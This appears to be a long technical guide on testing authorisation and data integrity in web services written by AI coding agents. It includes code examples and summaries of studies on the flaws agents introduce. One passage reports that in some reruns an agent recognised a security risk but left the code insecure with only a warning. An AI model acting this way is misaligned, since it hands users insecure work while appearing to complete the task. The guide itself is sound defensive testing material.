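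### Access that has ended

Looking up permissions takes time, so many services store the result and reuse it. A service that does this can check every request and still grant access to someone whose permission has ended. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards this practice because the system must update every stored result whenever somebody's authority changes.

A test therefore has to use the access before ending it:

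```python
def test_previous_owner_is_refused():
    doc = service.store(user="alice", text="Lease, flat 4")
    assert service.read(user="alice", document=doc).status == 200

    service.transfer(user="admin", document=doc, to="carol")
    assert service.read(user="carol", document=doc).status == 200
    assert service.read(user="alice", document=doc).status == 403
```

Alice's first request lets the service cache her permission to read the lease. Without it, the last request would cause a fresh lookup, and the test would pass even if the service never updated its cache. Carol's request confirms that the transfer worked.

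Testing that logins expire requires a clock that the test can control. If a token lasts an hour, the service should accept it after 59 minutes and reject it after 61. Signing out should end access at once, which a test can check by saving Alice's token, signing her out and sending the token again.

The specification must also define what happens to an operation that is already running when the user's access is revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, while cutting the user off immediately may be very disruptive. A tester cannot write the assertion for a half-finished download until somebody has decided whether it should finish or stop.

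### New routes

A complete table becomes incomplete as soon as an agent adds a route. Most web frameworks can list the routes of a running program, so a test can compare that list with the table:

```python
def test_every_route_has_an_entry():
    assert set(service.routes()) == set(ROUTES_IN_POLICY)
```

If the agent adds a route for printing documents, this test fails until somebody adds "Print" to the policy, which brings ten new cells. Real applications need many more cells. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 open-source projects with a median of 220 routes, or 2,200 cells with our users and states. One project had 999 routes. A program can generate most of these tests, but people still have to decide the policy. Grouping routes that share a rule helps.

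The list must come from the running program, because routes can appear without anyone writing code for them. Eclipse Foundation's *Security Incident Review* describes how the foundation exposed user data in 2025 by enabling a standard module of its website software without the recommended restrictions. The module created a public route that nobody needed. Logs for the previous few months showed requests only from the researcher who reported the problem and the staff who confirmed his report.

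Comparing routes would not have detected the OpenReview flaw if the search route was already in the table and only its handling of the filter was new. A stricter test would also compare the parameters each route accepts.

### Leaks that no single reply reveals

Suppose Bob searches for "lease". The service returns his only matching document and reports "2 matches". The reply contains no text from Alice's lease, and the one document in it belongs to Bob, so the assertions so far would pass. But Bob can tell from the count that somebody else has a document containing the word. If he can search for phrases, he can try "flat 1", "flat 2" and so on to gradually work out what the hidden document says.

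Saltzer and Schroeder had already mentioned that someone could learn hidden data from statistics and indexes without having access to it. In this example, a tester who thinks to check the count can assert that it equals 1. That approach fails when nobody knows the correct value in advance. Many search engines give rare words more weight than common ones when they rank results. If the service counts words across all documents, Alice's lease makes "lease" more common and lowers the score of Bob's document, perhaps from 1.52 to 1.37, and a tester can't tell from 1.37 alone that anything is wrong.

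A tester can find such a leak by comparing two runs. Both start with the same documents for Bob, but Alice's hidden documents differ. If Bob makes the same requests in both runs, he should receive the same replies. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. For any two states s and s′ that agree on everything Bob may see, and any sequence of requests r that Bob makes:

replies to Bob(s, r) = replies to Bob(s′, r)

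The corresponding test has one assertion, which compares the two runs:

```python
def bobs_search(hidden_text):
    service = new_service(clock="2026-12-01 09:00", seed=1)
    service.store(user="bob", text="Lease, garage")
    service.store(user="alice", text=hidden_text)
    return service.search(user="bob", query="lease")

def test_search_does_not_depend_on_hidden_documents():
    assert bobs_search("Lease, flat 4") == bobs_search("Soup recipe")
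```

The tester does not need to know the correct count or score, only that Alice's document must not affect it. The fixed clock and random seed prevent harmless differences between replies, such as the printed time. The tester must choose the hidden texts carefully, because two soup recipes would probably produce the same reply even from a leaky service. A second comparison, with and without Alice's document, would test whether Bob can detect that it exists.

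Applying that second comparison to `read` exposes a problem in the specification. Bob's request for Alice's document returns 403 if the document exists and 404 if it does not. This difference violates noninterference, even though the service does exactly what we assumed the specification requires. Whoever owns the specification must either accept that strangers can find out which documents exist or change the refusal to 404.

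Some exceptions are unavoidable. When a new customer chooses a username that is already taken, the service must refuse it, which reveals that the other account exists. The specification should list such exceptions, and the test can leave them out of the comparison. Response times are harder to test because they vary between identical runs. A search might take longer when there are more hidden matches, and detecting that would require many repetitions and a statistical comparison.

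### Authorisation in AI-written applications

The security benchmarks described earlier rarely test authorisation, but researchers have audited complete applications. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied applications that an agent wrote from a person's description in ordinary language. They searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable. From 74,800 repositories, they selected 9,041 substantial applications in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code.

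Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the researchers audited a random 200. Two AI agents examined each application, using two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and discarding flaws that attackers could not exploit, the researchers had 1,287 candidates. Two researchers checked each candidate by hand and agreed on 1,186.

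| Type of flaw | Number | Share of applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection (the program runs a user's input as code) | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| All types | 1,186 | 91% |

Broken access control was the most common type of flaw, and 79% of these flaws were of critical or high severity, compared with 66% of all flaws (calculated from the published counts). About three quarters of the access control flaws were in server-side code, where denial tests like those above could reach them.

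The study has no comparison group of applications written by people, so it cannot show that agents do worse than programmers. Many of the creators were probably amateurs without a specification or a reviewer, and a company's payment service may well have fewer flaws. The flaws themselves are well supported, since two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the study's results and found no additional flaws.

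Deng and colleagues also investigated how each flaw arose. Of the flaws, 55% broke a necessary security rule that was not in the request, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 9% arose because the agent added a protection in one place but not in others. In one application, it wrote a check for a new group of routes and left 11 older request handlers unprotected. A table with an entry for every route would have included those handlers.

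To find out what reduces such flaws, the researchers took 70 of them, restored the code to its state before each flaw appeared, and gave an agent the same task again. They ran each task three times in each of eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline configuration used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request.

| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
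| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has additional security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Neither asking the agent to review its own work nor using a stronger model helped much. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but left the code insecure, often with a warning or a comment. The 70 flaws included several types, so the percentages are not rates of broken access control.

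In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, the agent wrote secure code in some of three identical runs and insecure code in others. A team therefore cannot rely on an agent's good record with a similar task and should run its denial tests on every change.

### When the specification is silent

The example table omits administrators. If the specification does not cover them either, an agent can only guess what access they should have, and the surrounding code is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues note that applications rarely document their access policy, so the source code, including its flaws, is often the only specification. Static detectors of missing checks have the same problem, because code that is wrong in one application can be right in another.

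A long specification does not help if it omits the access rules. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the detailed technical request made flaws much more likely to return than the short one. The researchers think the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgement about security.

Whoever is responsible for the data decides who may access it. Saltzer and Schroeder define unauthorised access as access contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. In one of their examples, an airline does not let its reservation agents print passenger lists, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. No programmer could have derived that rule from the reservation software. Likewise, whether support staff may read a customer's lease depends on what the organisation has promised its customers and what the law requires.

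The service should refuse access until somebody decides whether to allow it. Support staff may then be unable to help a customer whose document won't open, but they will report the problem. If the service allowed access by default, customers would probably never find out.

The answer may depend on a condition. For example, the organisation might let administrators read a document only while its owner has an open support request. The table then needs a third state, "live, with a support request", which makes 90 cells. The new denial test checks that an administrator can't read the document without an open request, and its control is the same administrator with a request open. As the OpenRemote flaw showed, the rule must also specify whose documents an administrator may read.

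The example policy has another gap, which is not visible in any single cell. An administrator may not read Alice's lease, but she may transfer it to any new owner, including herself, and then read it as the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that finding out whether someone can reach a file also requires checking whether they can change who has access to it. Forbidding administrators to transfer documents to themselves would not be enough, because two administrators could transfer documents to each other. The organisation could require Alice's consent to any transfer. The denial test would then have an administrator try to transfer the lease to herself without that consent and try to read it. It would assert that both requests fail and that Alice still owns the document.

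## Assertions that test data integrity

Rule 2 of the documents service, that retrying a payment never charges twice, is one case of data integrity. Authorisation does not guarantee it, because Alice may have permission for every request in a sequence that ends with two charges on her card. Some integrity rules restrict what the stored data may look like, and others restrict how it may change. The full property therefore has two parts:

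for every state s that the program can reach, I(s) is true

for every step from a state s to the next state s′, R(s, s′) is true

I stands for all the invariants together, such as "each payment has at most one charge". R stands for the rules on changes, such as "the amount of a completed charge stays the same". No invariant can express the second rule, because charges of 70 and 80 are both valid. Only comparing the data before and after shows that the amount changed.

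### Reading back the stored data

A service can send a correct reply and still store the wrong data, so a test has to look at both:

```python
def test_retry_charges_once():
    first = service.pay(user="alice", amount=80, key="k1")
    retry = service.pay(user="alice", amount=80, key="k1")
    assert first.status == 200
    assert retry == first

    assert database.charges(key="k1") == [80]
    assert card_company.charges(key="k1") == [80]
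```

The assertions about the replies would pass even if the service charged the card again and then returned its earlier reply, but the last two assertions would catch this. `card_company` stands in for the real card company and keeps a list of the charges it makes. The test needs to check this list as well as the database, because a faulty service might charge the card twice and overwrite the first record with the second. The test should read the database over its own connection, since the service's connection can see changes that the database has not yet made permanent.

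This test sends the retry immediately, but a real retry may arrive much later. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) explains that a draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each server set a limit on how long it keeps a key. If the service deletes keys after 24 hours and Alice's phone, which has been offline, sends the retry after 25, the service treats it as a new payment. A second version of the test should therefore move the clock forward by the longest delay the app's retry settings allow.

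### Values, relations and totals

Suppose the service also sells printed copies of documents at 5 each. Two invariants apply to every order:

```python
def check_orders():
    for order in database.orders():
        assert order.quantity >= 1
        assert order.total == order.quantity * PRICES[order.item]
```

A test can order −3 copies, or send a request for 2 copies that sets the price to 0.01, and then call `check_orders`. The check passes if the service either refuses the order priced at 0.01 or charges the list price for it. The test should also place an ordinary order and confirm that it is in the database, because otherwise a service that stored nothing would pass.

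Agents often leave out data integrity rules when nobody states them. The security startup Tenzai tested five coding tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Replit and Devin, according to Holmes and McLaughlin's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*. SecurityWeek reports that four of the five allowed negative orders when the prompt did not forbid them, and three allowed products with a negative price.

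DryRun Security, which sells code-review software, had Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each build two applications from realistic specifications without any security guidance. One application tracked children's allergies, and the other was an online racing game. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that DryRun found 143 security issues, and that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. Both applications had broken access control, and all three agents' games accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's browser without checking them on the server.

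DryRun is a vendor, and the counts in its study depend on its own tool. Help Net Security mentions no comparison with human-written programs, and newer models have since replaced the three that DryRun tested. The flaw is easy to test for, though. A test can send a balance of 1,000,000 and assert that the stored balance has not changed.

A service may check one value and then use another. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova's *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark* describes a checkout that refuses negative tips. The check looks for the tip in the web address first and then in the body of the request, but the code that charges the customer looks in the body first. A customer who puts 20 in the address and −50 in the body passes the check and pays 50 less than the order total. A test that sends only −50 in the body would miss the flaw, because the service would refuse the request as expected. To find the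 flaw, a test must send both values and assert that the amount charged is at least the order total.

Other invariants relate records to each other. Every charge must belong to an existing payment, and the refunds for a charge must never total more than the charge. The second rule would catch another of Konstantinov and Iarlykanova's examples, in which a customer gets five refunds for the same item.

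Some operations must leave a total unchanged. If Alice sends Bob 30 from her prepaid balance, the sum of all customers' balances should stay the same. A test that asserts this catches amounts lost to rounding, as when the service splits 100 three ways and credits each person with 33.33. The assertion would miss a transfer to the wrong customer and would pass if no transfer happened, so the test should also check Alice's and Bob's balances.

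### Operations that stop halfway

An operation may stop between two steps if the server restarts or the program runs out of memory. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes a refund function, written by a language model, that adds 50 to the customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. If the server stops between these steps, the customer has the money but the order still counts as paid. When an operator runs the refund again, the customer may receive another 50.

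The usual protection is a transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. A test can check for it by stopping the function before each of its writes in turn:

```python
def test_refund_after_crash():
    for n in range(WRITES_IN_REFUND):
        service = new_service(order_total=50)
        crash_before_write(n, service.refund)
        assert stored(service) in [(0, "paid"), (50, "refunded")]

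        service.refund()
        assert stored(service) == (50, "refunded")
```

`stored` reads the customer's credit and the order's status from the database. After the crash, the refund must have happened completely or not at all. After the second attempt, it must have happened exactly once.

Mahmud and colleagues tested 9,100 model-written solutions to 24 everyday server tasks in this way. The solutions came from ten models, including six fairly small ones that the researchers ran themselves. When the prompt did not mention crashes, 85% of the solutions worked in normal use. Of those working solutions, 39% left data half-updated after at least one of the crashes.

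Many of the others were safe only because of a setting. Python's library for the database SQLite normally opens a transaction before the first write, even if the code doesn't explicitly open one. In autocommit mode, which the web framework Django uses by default, the database saves each statement immediately. Of the database solutions that never left data half-updated in the normal mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode. Some of them used Python's `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but does not open one in autocommit mode, so a reviewer could easily miss the fault. A team should therefore run its crash tests in the mode its live service uses.

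The researchers added one sentence to the prompt asking that data stay consistent after a crash and that the operation be safe to run again. With this request, the share of working code from the four larger models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, that was unsafe in the normal mode fell from 26% to 6%, but 27% of their database code was still unsafe in autocommit mode. The models had only one attempt and could not run tests. An agent might do better, but it would miss the autocommit faults if it tested only in the normal mode.

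A transaction cannot undo anything outside the database, such as a card charge or a sent email. If the service crashes after charging the card but before recording the charge, the next attempt must send the card company the same idempotency key as the first. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' tasks, the prompt mentioned that the email system accepted such keys, but many solutions did not use them and sent the email twice.

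### Forbidden sequences and permanent records

A card payment usually has two stages. The card company first authorises it, which reserves the money, and the service later captures it, which collects the money. If the service refunds a payment that it never captured, it gives away money it did not receive. For a service that allows only full refunds, the rules fit in a table:

| Payment is | Capture | Cancel | Refund |
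|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | becomes captured | becomes cancelled | no |
| Captured | no | no | becomes refunded |
| Cancelled | no | no | no |
| Refunded | no | no | no |

Each of the nine forbidden cells needs a test that puts a payment in that state, attempts the operation, and asserts that neither the database nor the card company's list has changed. A retry with the same idempotency key is an exception because it should return the earlier result. Sion and April likewise recommend that testers, before seeing the code, test forbidden transitions such as paying twice or refunding an uncaptured payment.

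Checking each request on its own cannot find these faults, because every request is well formed and the customer is allowed to make it at some point. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) examines a similar problem in cashback schemes, where a customer keeps the reward for a purchase after getting a refund. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists this type of fault as "improper enforcement of behavioral workflow", and in 2025 OWASP published a separate top ten for business logic abuse.

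Some records must never change at all. If the service charges Alice the wrong amount, it should add a refund and leave the original charge in place, so that an auditor can see both. The assertion compares the list of charges and refunds before and after an operation:

```python
before = database.ledger()
service.refund(payment)
assert database.ledger()[:len(before)] == before
```

New entries may follow the old ones, but the old ones must not change. A check for valid values would miss an edit by the service that changed the original charge from 80 to 70, since both amounts are valid.

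### Migrations

A migration changes how a database stores existing data, and an agent may need one whenever it adds a feature. Suppose it converts payment amounts from whole currency units to cents. Comparing the number of payments before and after would reveal lost records, but not a payment of 80 that had become 80 cents. A better test compares the meaning of each record:

```python
before = {p.id: p.amount for p in database.payments()}
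migrate()
after = {p.id: p.amount_in_cents for p in database.payments()}
assert after == {id: amount * 100 for id, amount in before.items()}
```

The migration test should run on a copy of real data where privacy rules allow it, because old records often contain values that the current program no longer accepts. It should also interrupt the migration and run it again. One of Mahmud and colleagues' tasks was to add a column to a table and fill it. SQLite's Python library does not automatically open a transaction for changes to a table's structure, and 98% of the smaller models' working solutions were unsafe.

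### Two withdrawals at once

So far, each operation has finished or crashed before the next one began. A web server handles many requests at the same time, and correct steps can then combine into a wrong result. Suppose customers can withdraw money from their prepaid balance:

```python
def withdraw(user, amount):
    balance = accounts.read(user)
    if balance < amount:
        return Reply(409)
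    accounts.write(user, balance - amount)
    payouts.add(user, amount)
    return Reply(200)
```

Status code 409 means that the request conflicts with the current state. Two tests cover every line and branch. In one, Alice withdraws 80 from a balance of 100 and has 20 left. In the other, she asks for 120 and receives a refusal. Both tests pass. But if two requests for 80 arrive together, the service may carry them out like this:

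| Step | Stored balance | Paid out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Request A reads 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Request B reads 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A writes 20 and pays out 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| B writes 20 and pays out 80 | 20 | 160 | 180 |

Both requests pass the check, and Alice receives 160 from a balance of 100. An assertion that the balance is never negative passes because the stored balance is 20, but an assertion that balance plus payouts equals 100 fails because the sum is 180.

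The test has to make the requests overlap. If it only sends two requests at once, one may finish before the other starts, and the test will pass by luck. To prevent this, the test can pause each request after it reads the balance until the other has read it too. The pause needs a time limit, because in a correct service the second request may have to wait for the first to finish. The test should also assert that exactly one withdrawal succeeded, so that a service that refuses both fails.

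Putting the function into a transaction may not be enough, because the isolation level determines how far simultaneous transactions can affect each other. *Anomaly Pattern-guided Transaction Bug Testing in Relational Databases* (2025) lists the four levels defined by the SQL standard: Read Uncommitted, Read Committed, Repeatable Read and Serializable. At Read Committed, the default in PostgreSQL, a transaction cannot read another's changes until they are permanent, so both withdrawals can still read 100 before either has finished. At Serializable, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after the other. To achieve this, the database may cancel one of the withdrawals, which the service must then retry.

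A service can also stay at a lower isolation level and lock Alice's row when it reads her balance, which makes the other request wait. A level's name does not reliably indicate how a particular database behaves. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) found that MySQL could lose an update at its Repeatable Read level, which should have prevented this. Tests of simultaneous requests should therefore use the same database and isolation level as the live service.

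### Flaws of this kind in real applications

Attackers have used such flaws to steal money. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to the Bitcoin exchange Flexcoin, overdrawing one account after another until the exchange was empty. Flexcoin then closed.

Warszawski and Bailis looked for similar flaws in 12 widely used programs for running online shops. They recorded each program's database operations during normal use, searched the records for operations that could interfere with each other, and tried the attacks on their own installations. They found 22 vulnerabilities. Nine could corrupt the stock count, eight let a customer overspend a gift voucher, and five let a customer take goods without paying for them. For example, a customer could pay for a pen while adding a laptop to the same order. Serializable isolation alone would have prevented only five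 of the 22, because in the other 17 the program had not put all the related operations into one transaction.

Some developers write their own locks and checks instead of using database transactions. In *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 91 such cases in eight popular web applications. They found faults in 53, of which 28 had severe consequences such as overcharging customers. The most common cause was a lock that did not work properly, so a test that only checks whether the code takes a lock is weak evidence that the lock protects the data.

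A tester can sometimes find these faults without knowing the invariant. In *RACEDB*, Chen, Kwon and Lee ran pairs of requests both one after the other and at the same time, then compared the resulting data. They confirmed 39 vulnerabilities in 14 web applications, 18 of them previously unknown. In one shop, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both use a single-use coupon. Alice's withdrawals, run one after the other in either order, lead to a single payout of 80, so a simultaneous run that ends with two payouts must be wrong. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as times and record numbers.

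Much less is known about how AI-written code handles simultaneous requests. *CONCUR* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks mostly test sequential code, and offers 115 Java concurrency problems. Models showed weaknesses on them, but the problems come from a textbook and don't closely resemble a payment service with a shared database.

### Generating sequences of operations

A person who writes tests by hand tries only the sequences that come to mind. In property-based testing, a program generates the inputs and checks that a general property holds for all of them. Stateful testing extends this to sequences of operations:

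1. Start a fresh service with an empty database.
2. Choose an operation at random, such as paying, refunding or signing out, and choose its arguments.
3. Run the operation on the service.
4. Check every invariant, and compare the data before and after with the rules on permitted changes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sequence reaches a set length, then start a new sequence.
6. If a check fails, shrink the sequence. Remove an operation or simplify an argument, and run the result on a fresh service. Keep the change if the check still fails, and stop when no further change can be kept.

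Suppose an agent ties idempotency keys to the login session, although the specification ties them to the user. The earlier retry test passes because both of its requests belong to the same session. A generated sequence might fail after nine operations:

> sign in, store a document, pay 37 with key k2, pay 80 with key k1, read the document, sign out, sign in, search, pay 80 with key k1

The last payment creates a second charge for Alice and key k1. Shrinking removes the document, the search and the payment with k2, none of which matters. It also removes "sign out", because signing in again starts a new session anyway, and reduces the amount to 1. Four operations remain:

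> sign in, pay 1 with key k1, sign in, pay 1 with key k1

A developer can see the cause at once, which would have been harder with the original nine steps.

If every payment had a new random key, the test would never retry a payment, so the generator should draw from two or three keys. Refunds need to refer to existing payments, or nearly all of them will fail simply because there is no payment to refund. The generator should also attempt forbidden operations and trigger crashes.

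This procedure runs the operations one at a time, so it would not find the fault in `withdraw`. A tester can have it run some pairs of operations at the same time, but a failure may then depend on timing and disappear when the sequence runs again, which makes shrinking unreliable. Sion and April's example verification report lists simultaneous retries on several servers under "not verified" because the test environment could not reproduce them.

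### Rules that the database can enforce

A test checks the writes it makes, while a database constraint applies to every write, including those from a later agent's code or a script that somebody runs once. Wherever a constraint can express a rule, it is usually the better protection. This table definition contains several:

```sql
CREATE TABLE charges (
    payment_id INTEGER NOT NULL UNIQUE REFERENCES payments (id),
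    amount     INTEGER NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0)
);
```

`UNIQUE` allows only one charge for each payment, even if two retries arrive together. `REFERENCES` creates a foreign key, which requires the payment to exist, and `CHECK` rejects amounts of zero or less. `NOT NULL` rejects a charge that lacks a payment or an amount. The service must still insert the row before it contacts the card company, because rejecting a duplicate row cannot reverse a charge that has already happened.

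Common databases cannot express every rule this way. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that most of them limit `CHECK` to a single row and have no general way to declare rules that involve several tables.

| Rule | Protection |
|---|---|
| Amounts are positive | `CHECK` |
| Each payment has at most one charge | `UNIQUE` |
| Every charge belongs to a payment | Foreign key |
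| Nobody alters a completed charge | The service's database account has no permission to update or delete charges |
| Refunds never exceed the charge | Row lock or Serializable isolation, with tests |
| Balance plus payouts equals the money paid in | Row lock or Serializable isolation, with tests |

A trigger, code that the database runs on every relevant write, can add up the refunds and reject one that takes the total over the limit. But at the Read Committed isolation level, when two refunds are made at the same time, the check on each may leave out the other, so the trigger also needs a lock or Serializable isolation.

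Checks in the application have the same weakness. The slides *What happens when you create a user in Rails?* summarise a survey of 67 projects built with the web framework Rails, which found that most consistency checks were in the application. To keep email addresses unique, Rails looks for an existing user with the address and then inserts the new one. Two people who sign up with the same address at the same moment can both pass the check and create duplicate records. A `UNIQUE` constraint in the database prevents this.

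Kalumin and Deshpande also tested whether language models would enforce rules that the database did not. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to write database commands for six situations, each governed by a rule such as "an instructor has at most five advisees". When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check. When the prompt listed them, the 60 answers varied widely:

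| Response to the stated rules | Answers |
|---|---|
| Makes the change only if the rule allows it, but reports no error otherwise | 40 |
| Checks the rule and reports an error | 15 |
| No check | 4 |
| Empty answer | 1 |

After the most common type of command, the program must check how many rows changed, or it may tell the customer that a rejected payment succeeded. Many of the checks could also fail when two requests overlapped, and only one answer used Serializable isolation with retries. The researchers read the commands but did not run them against each other, so the study shows which faults are possible but not how often they would occur. Still, stating a rule in the prompt is clearly weaker than declaring it in the database.

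A database constraint needs tests because a later migration might remove it. One test should attempt the forbidden write directly on a database configured like the live one and assert that it fails. A simplified substitute may behave differently. SQLite, for instance, normally ignores foreign keys unless the program turns them on. Another test should send two retries of the same payment at once and assert that both responses report the same successful payment. Without this test, developers could miss a case where the constraint blocks the second charge but the service reports an error, and the customer reasonably tries to pay again with a new idempotency key.

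## From passing tests to a claim about every request

Suppose the documents service passes all the tests described so far. It has then behaved correctly on the requests that those tests made. But Rules 1 and 2 cover every possible request, so a team needs some reason to believe that the service also behaves correctly on requests that no test has tried.

### The rule of three

Statistics offers a reason if the tests are a random sample of the requests that the service will receive. Let p be the share of requests that the service handles wrongly. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

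(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests.

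The rule also assumes that a test fails whenever the service returns a wrong result. If the assertions detect only a share d of wrong results, n passing tests limit p × d rather than p, so the bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For example, if the assertions detect one wrong result in ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 3,000 passing tests. The AI-written tests that Hamidi and colleagues studied detected fewer than one in ten of the hard faults they triggered.

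### Forbidden requests and attackers

Ordinary traffic is a poor sample for testing authorisation because few ordinary requests are forbidden. Suppose one request in a thousand is. A service with no ownership check handles exactly those requests wrongly, so its failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate therefore doesn't rule out a service that lets anyone read anyone's data.

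A tester can instead sample only from the forbidden requests. The example with 1,000 users had 9,990,000 forbidden pairs of user and document. If the service correctly refuses 3,000 of these pairs chosen at random, the share that leaks is below 0.1%, but about 10,000 pairs could still leak.

Even this bound does not hold against attackers. The rule of three assumes that requests arrive as randomly as the test inputs did, but an attacker searches for a request that fails and then sends it as often as they like. In an earlier example, visitors who had not signed in could read the documents of anyone who had closed their account. Random traffic might almost never include such a request, and 3,000 random tests would probably miss it, but an attacker has to think of it only once. Security against attackers therefore depends on whether any failing request exists, and a low failure rate does not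 rule that out.

If the code treats all users of one kind alike, the denial tests from the policy table support a broader claim than random tests do. However, passing tests cannot establish that the code treats them alike.

### Programs that passed the visible tests

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* measured how often code that passes one set of tests fails another. The researchers used 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, covering 16 categories of weakness. They used a test harness called SecTDD to collect 2,705 attempts from five models in the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

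Each task had visible and hidden tests, divided by kind of behaviour or attack. A hidden test might attack the same weakness as a visible one, but with a different encoding, delimiter or depth of nesting. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden tests with deep subdomains, embedded user names and encoded delimiters.

In some attempts, the model received only a description of the task, and in others it also received the visible tests. In a third group, SecTDD ran the visible tests on the finished program and sent the failures back to the model, which could revise its code twice. A program counted as passing only if it passed both the functional and the security tests. Each row of the table covers 465 attempts.

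| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Description, then all failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Description, then selected failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

Showing the tests to the models improved the code overall. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark, although it fell in two of them. But passing the visible tests became weaker evidence of correctness, because more of the programs that passed them had hidden faults.

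Repair had a similar effect. The repair attempts started from the same programs as the first row, and SecTDD didn't change programs that already passed. From this we can calculate that repair with all-failure reports got another 147 programs to pass the visible tests. Of these, 37 (25%) failed a hidden test, compared with 5.6% of the programs that passed without repair. The repaired programs may have involved harder tasks, so the repairs themselves may not have caused the higher failure rate. Still, a team that sees only the final passing result can't tell which programs needed repair.

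Repair had no effect when every visible test passed. In one combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the visible tests in advance and passed all of them in all 55 attempts, so the repair loop never started and allowing more rounds would not have helped. The published score of 81.8% on the hidden tests means that 10 of those programs were faulty, though the researchers' discussion mentions only five.

The percentages will not transfer directly to a coding agent working in a repository, because the tasks were single functions or small components and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. With only 31 tasks, none of the comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing (the smallest p-value was 0.125). Under every method in the table, though, some programs passed every visible security test and were still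 insecure, and that finding does not depend on a significant difference between methods.

### Why data-flow tools miss a missing check

A team that wants to cover all requests can use static analysis to look for faults in the code. Static analysis examines a program's source without running it, so it can check execution paths that no test runs.

The most familiar static analysis tools trace data from the places where a user's input enters a program to operations that are dangerous with unchecked input, such as a database query. They have a list of each and report any path from one to the other. The same lists work for many programs, because no program should let a visitor rewrite its queries.

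A missing ownership check does not create a suspicious path. In both versions of `read`, the document's identifier passes from the request to the lookup, and the text returns to the user. The only difference is that the secure version compares the owner with the user, which is necessary only because of rule 1. In a service where everyone shares all documents, the version without the comparison would be correct.

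Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, do have rules about authorisation. According to Duarte and colleagues, these rules look for a framework's standard guard, such as a line that requires a login. Bob gets past that guard because he has logged in.

### Inferring what each route should guarantee

Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA, a tool in which language-model agents work out the missing rule from the application's code:

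1. An agent identifies the framework, the database and the way the application decides who may see which records.
2. Two agents write search patterns for routes, checks and database queries. An ordinary program applies the patterns and produces a map of the routes and the code behind each one.
3. For each route, an agent lists the properties that the route should guarantee, such as "only the owner receives an invoice", and looks for the code that enforces them.
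4. The agent tries to describe a request that the route would accept and the property forbids. If it can, it reports a flaw.

The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 published access-control flaws. It found 19, and for 17 of these it stopped reporting the flaw once the developers had fixed it. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the same code. An agent that used the same language model without the map found three. It was allowed 200 steps but took 59 on average, usually ending the search itself as complete. Going through the routes one by one accounted for nearly all of ABSENTIA's advantage.

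ABSENTIA still missed 11 of the 30 flaws. In three cases the route was not on the map, and in the other eight an agent read the right route but did not report the flaw. A report with no findings is therefore weak evidence that a service is secure. False alarms are also common. ABSENTIA produced about 77 findings per application. An automatic verifier confirmed half of them, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a sample. The median cost was $44 per application. Repeating the analysis after a typical change can reuse 37% of the earlier results.

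Because ABSENTIA infers the access rules from the code, it would probably accept a rule that every route gets wrong in the same way.

### Checking the model's claims about the code

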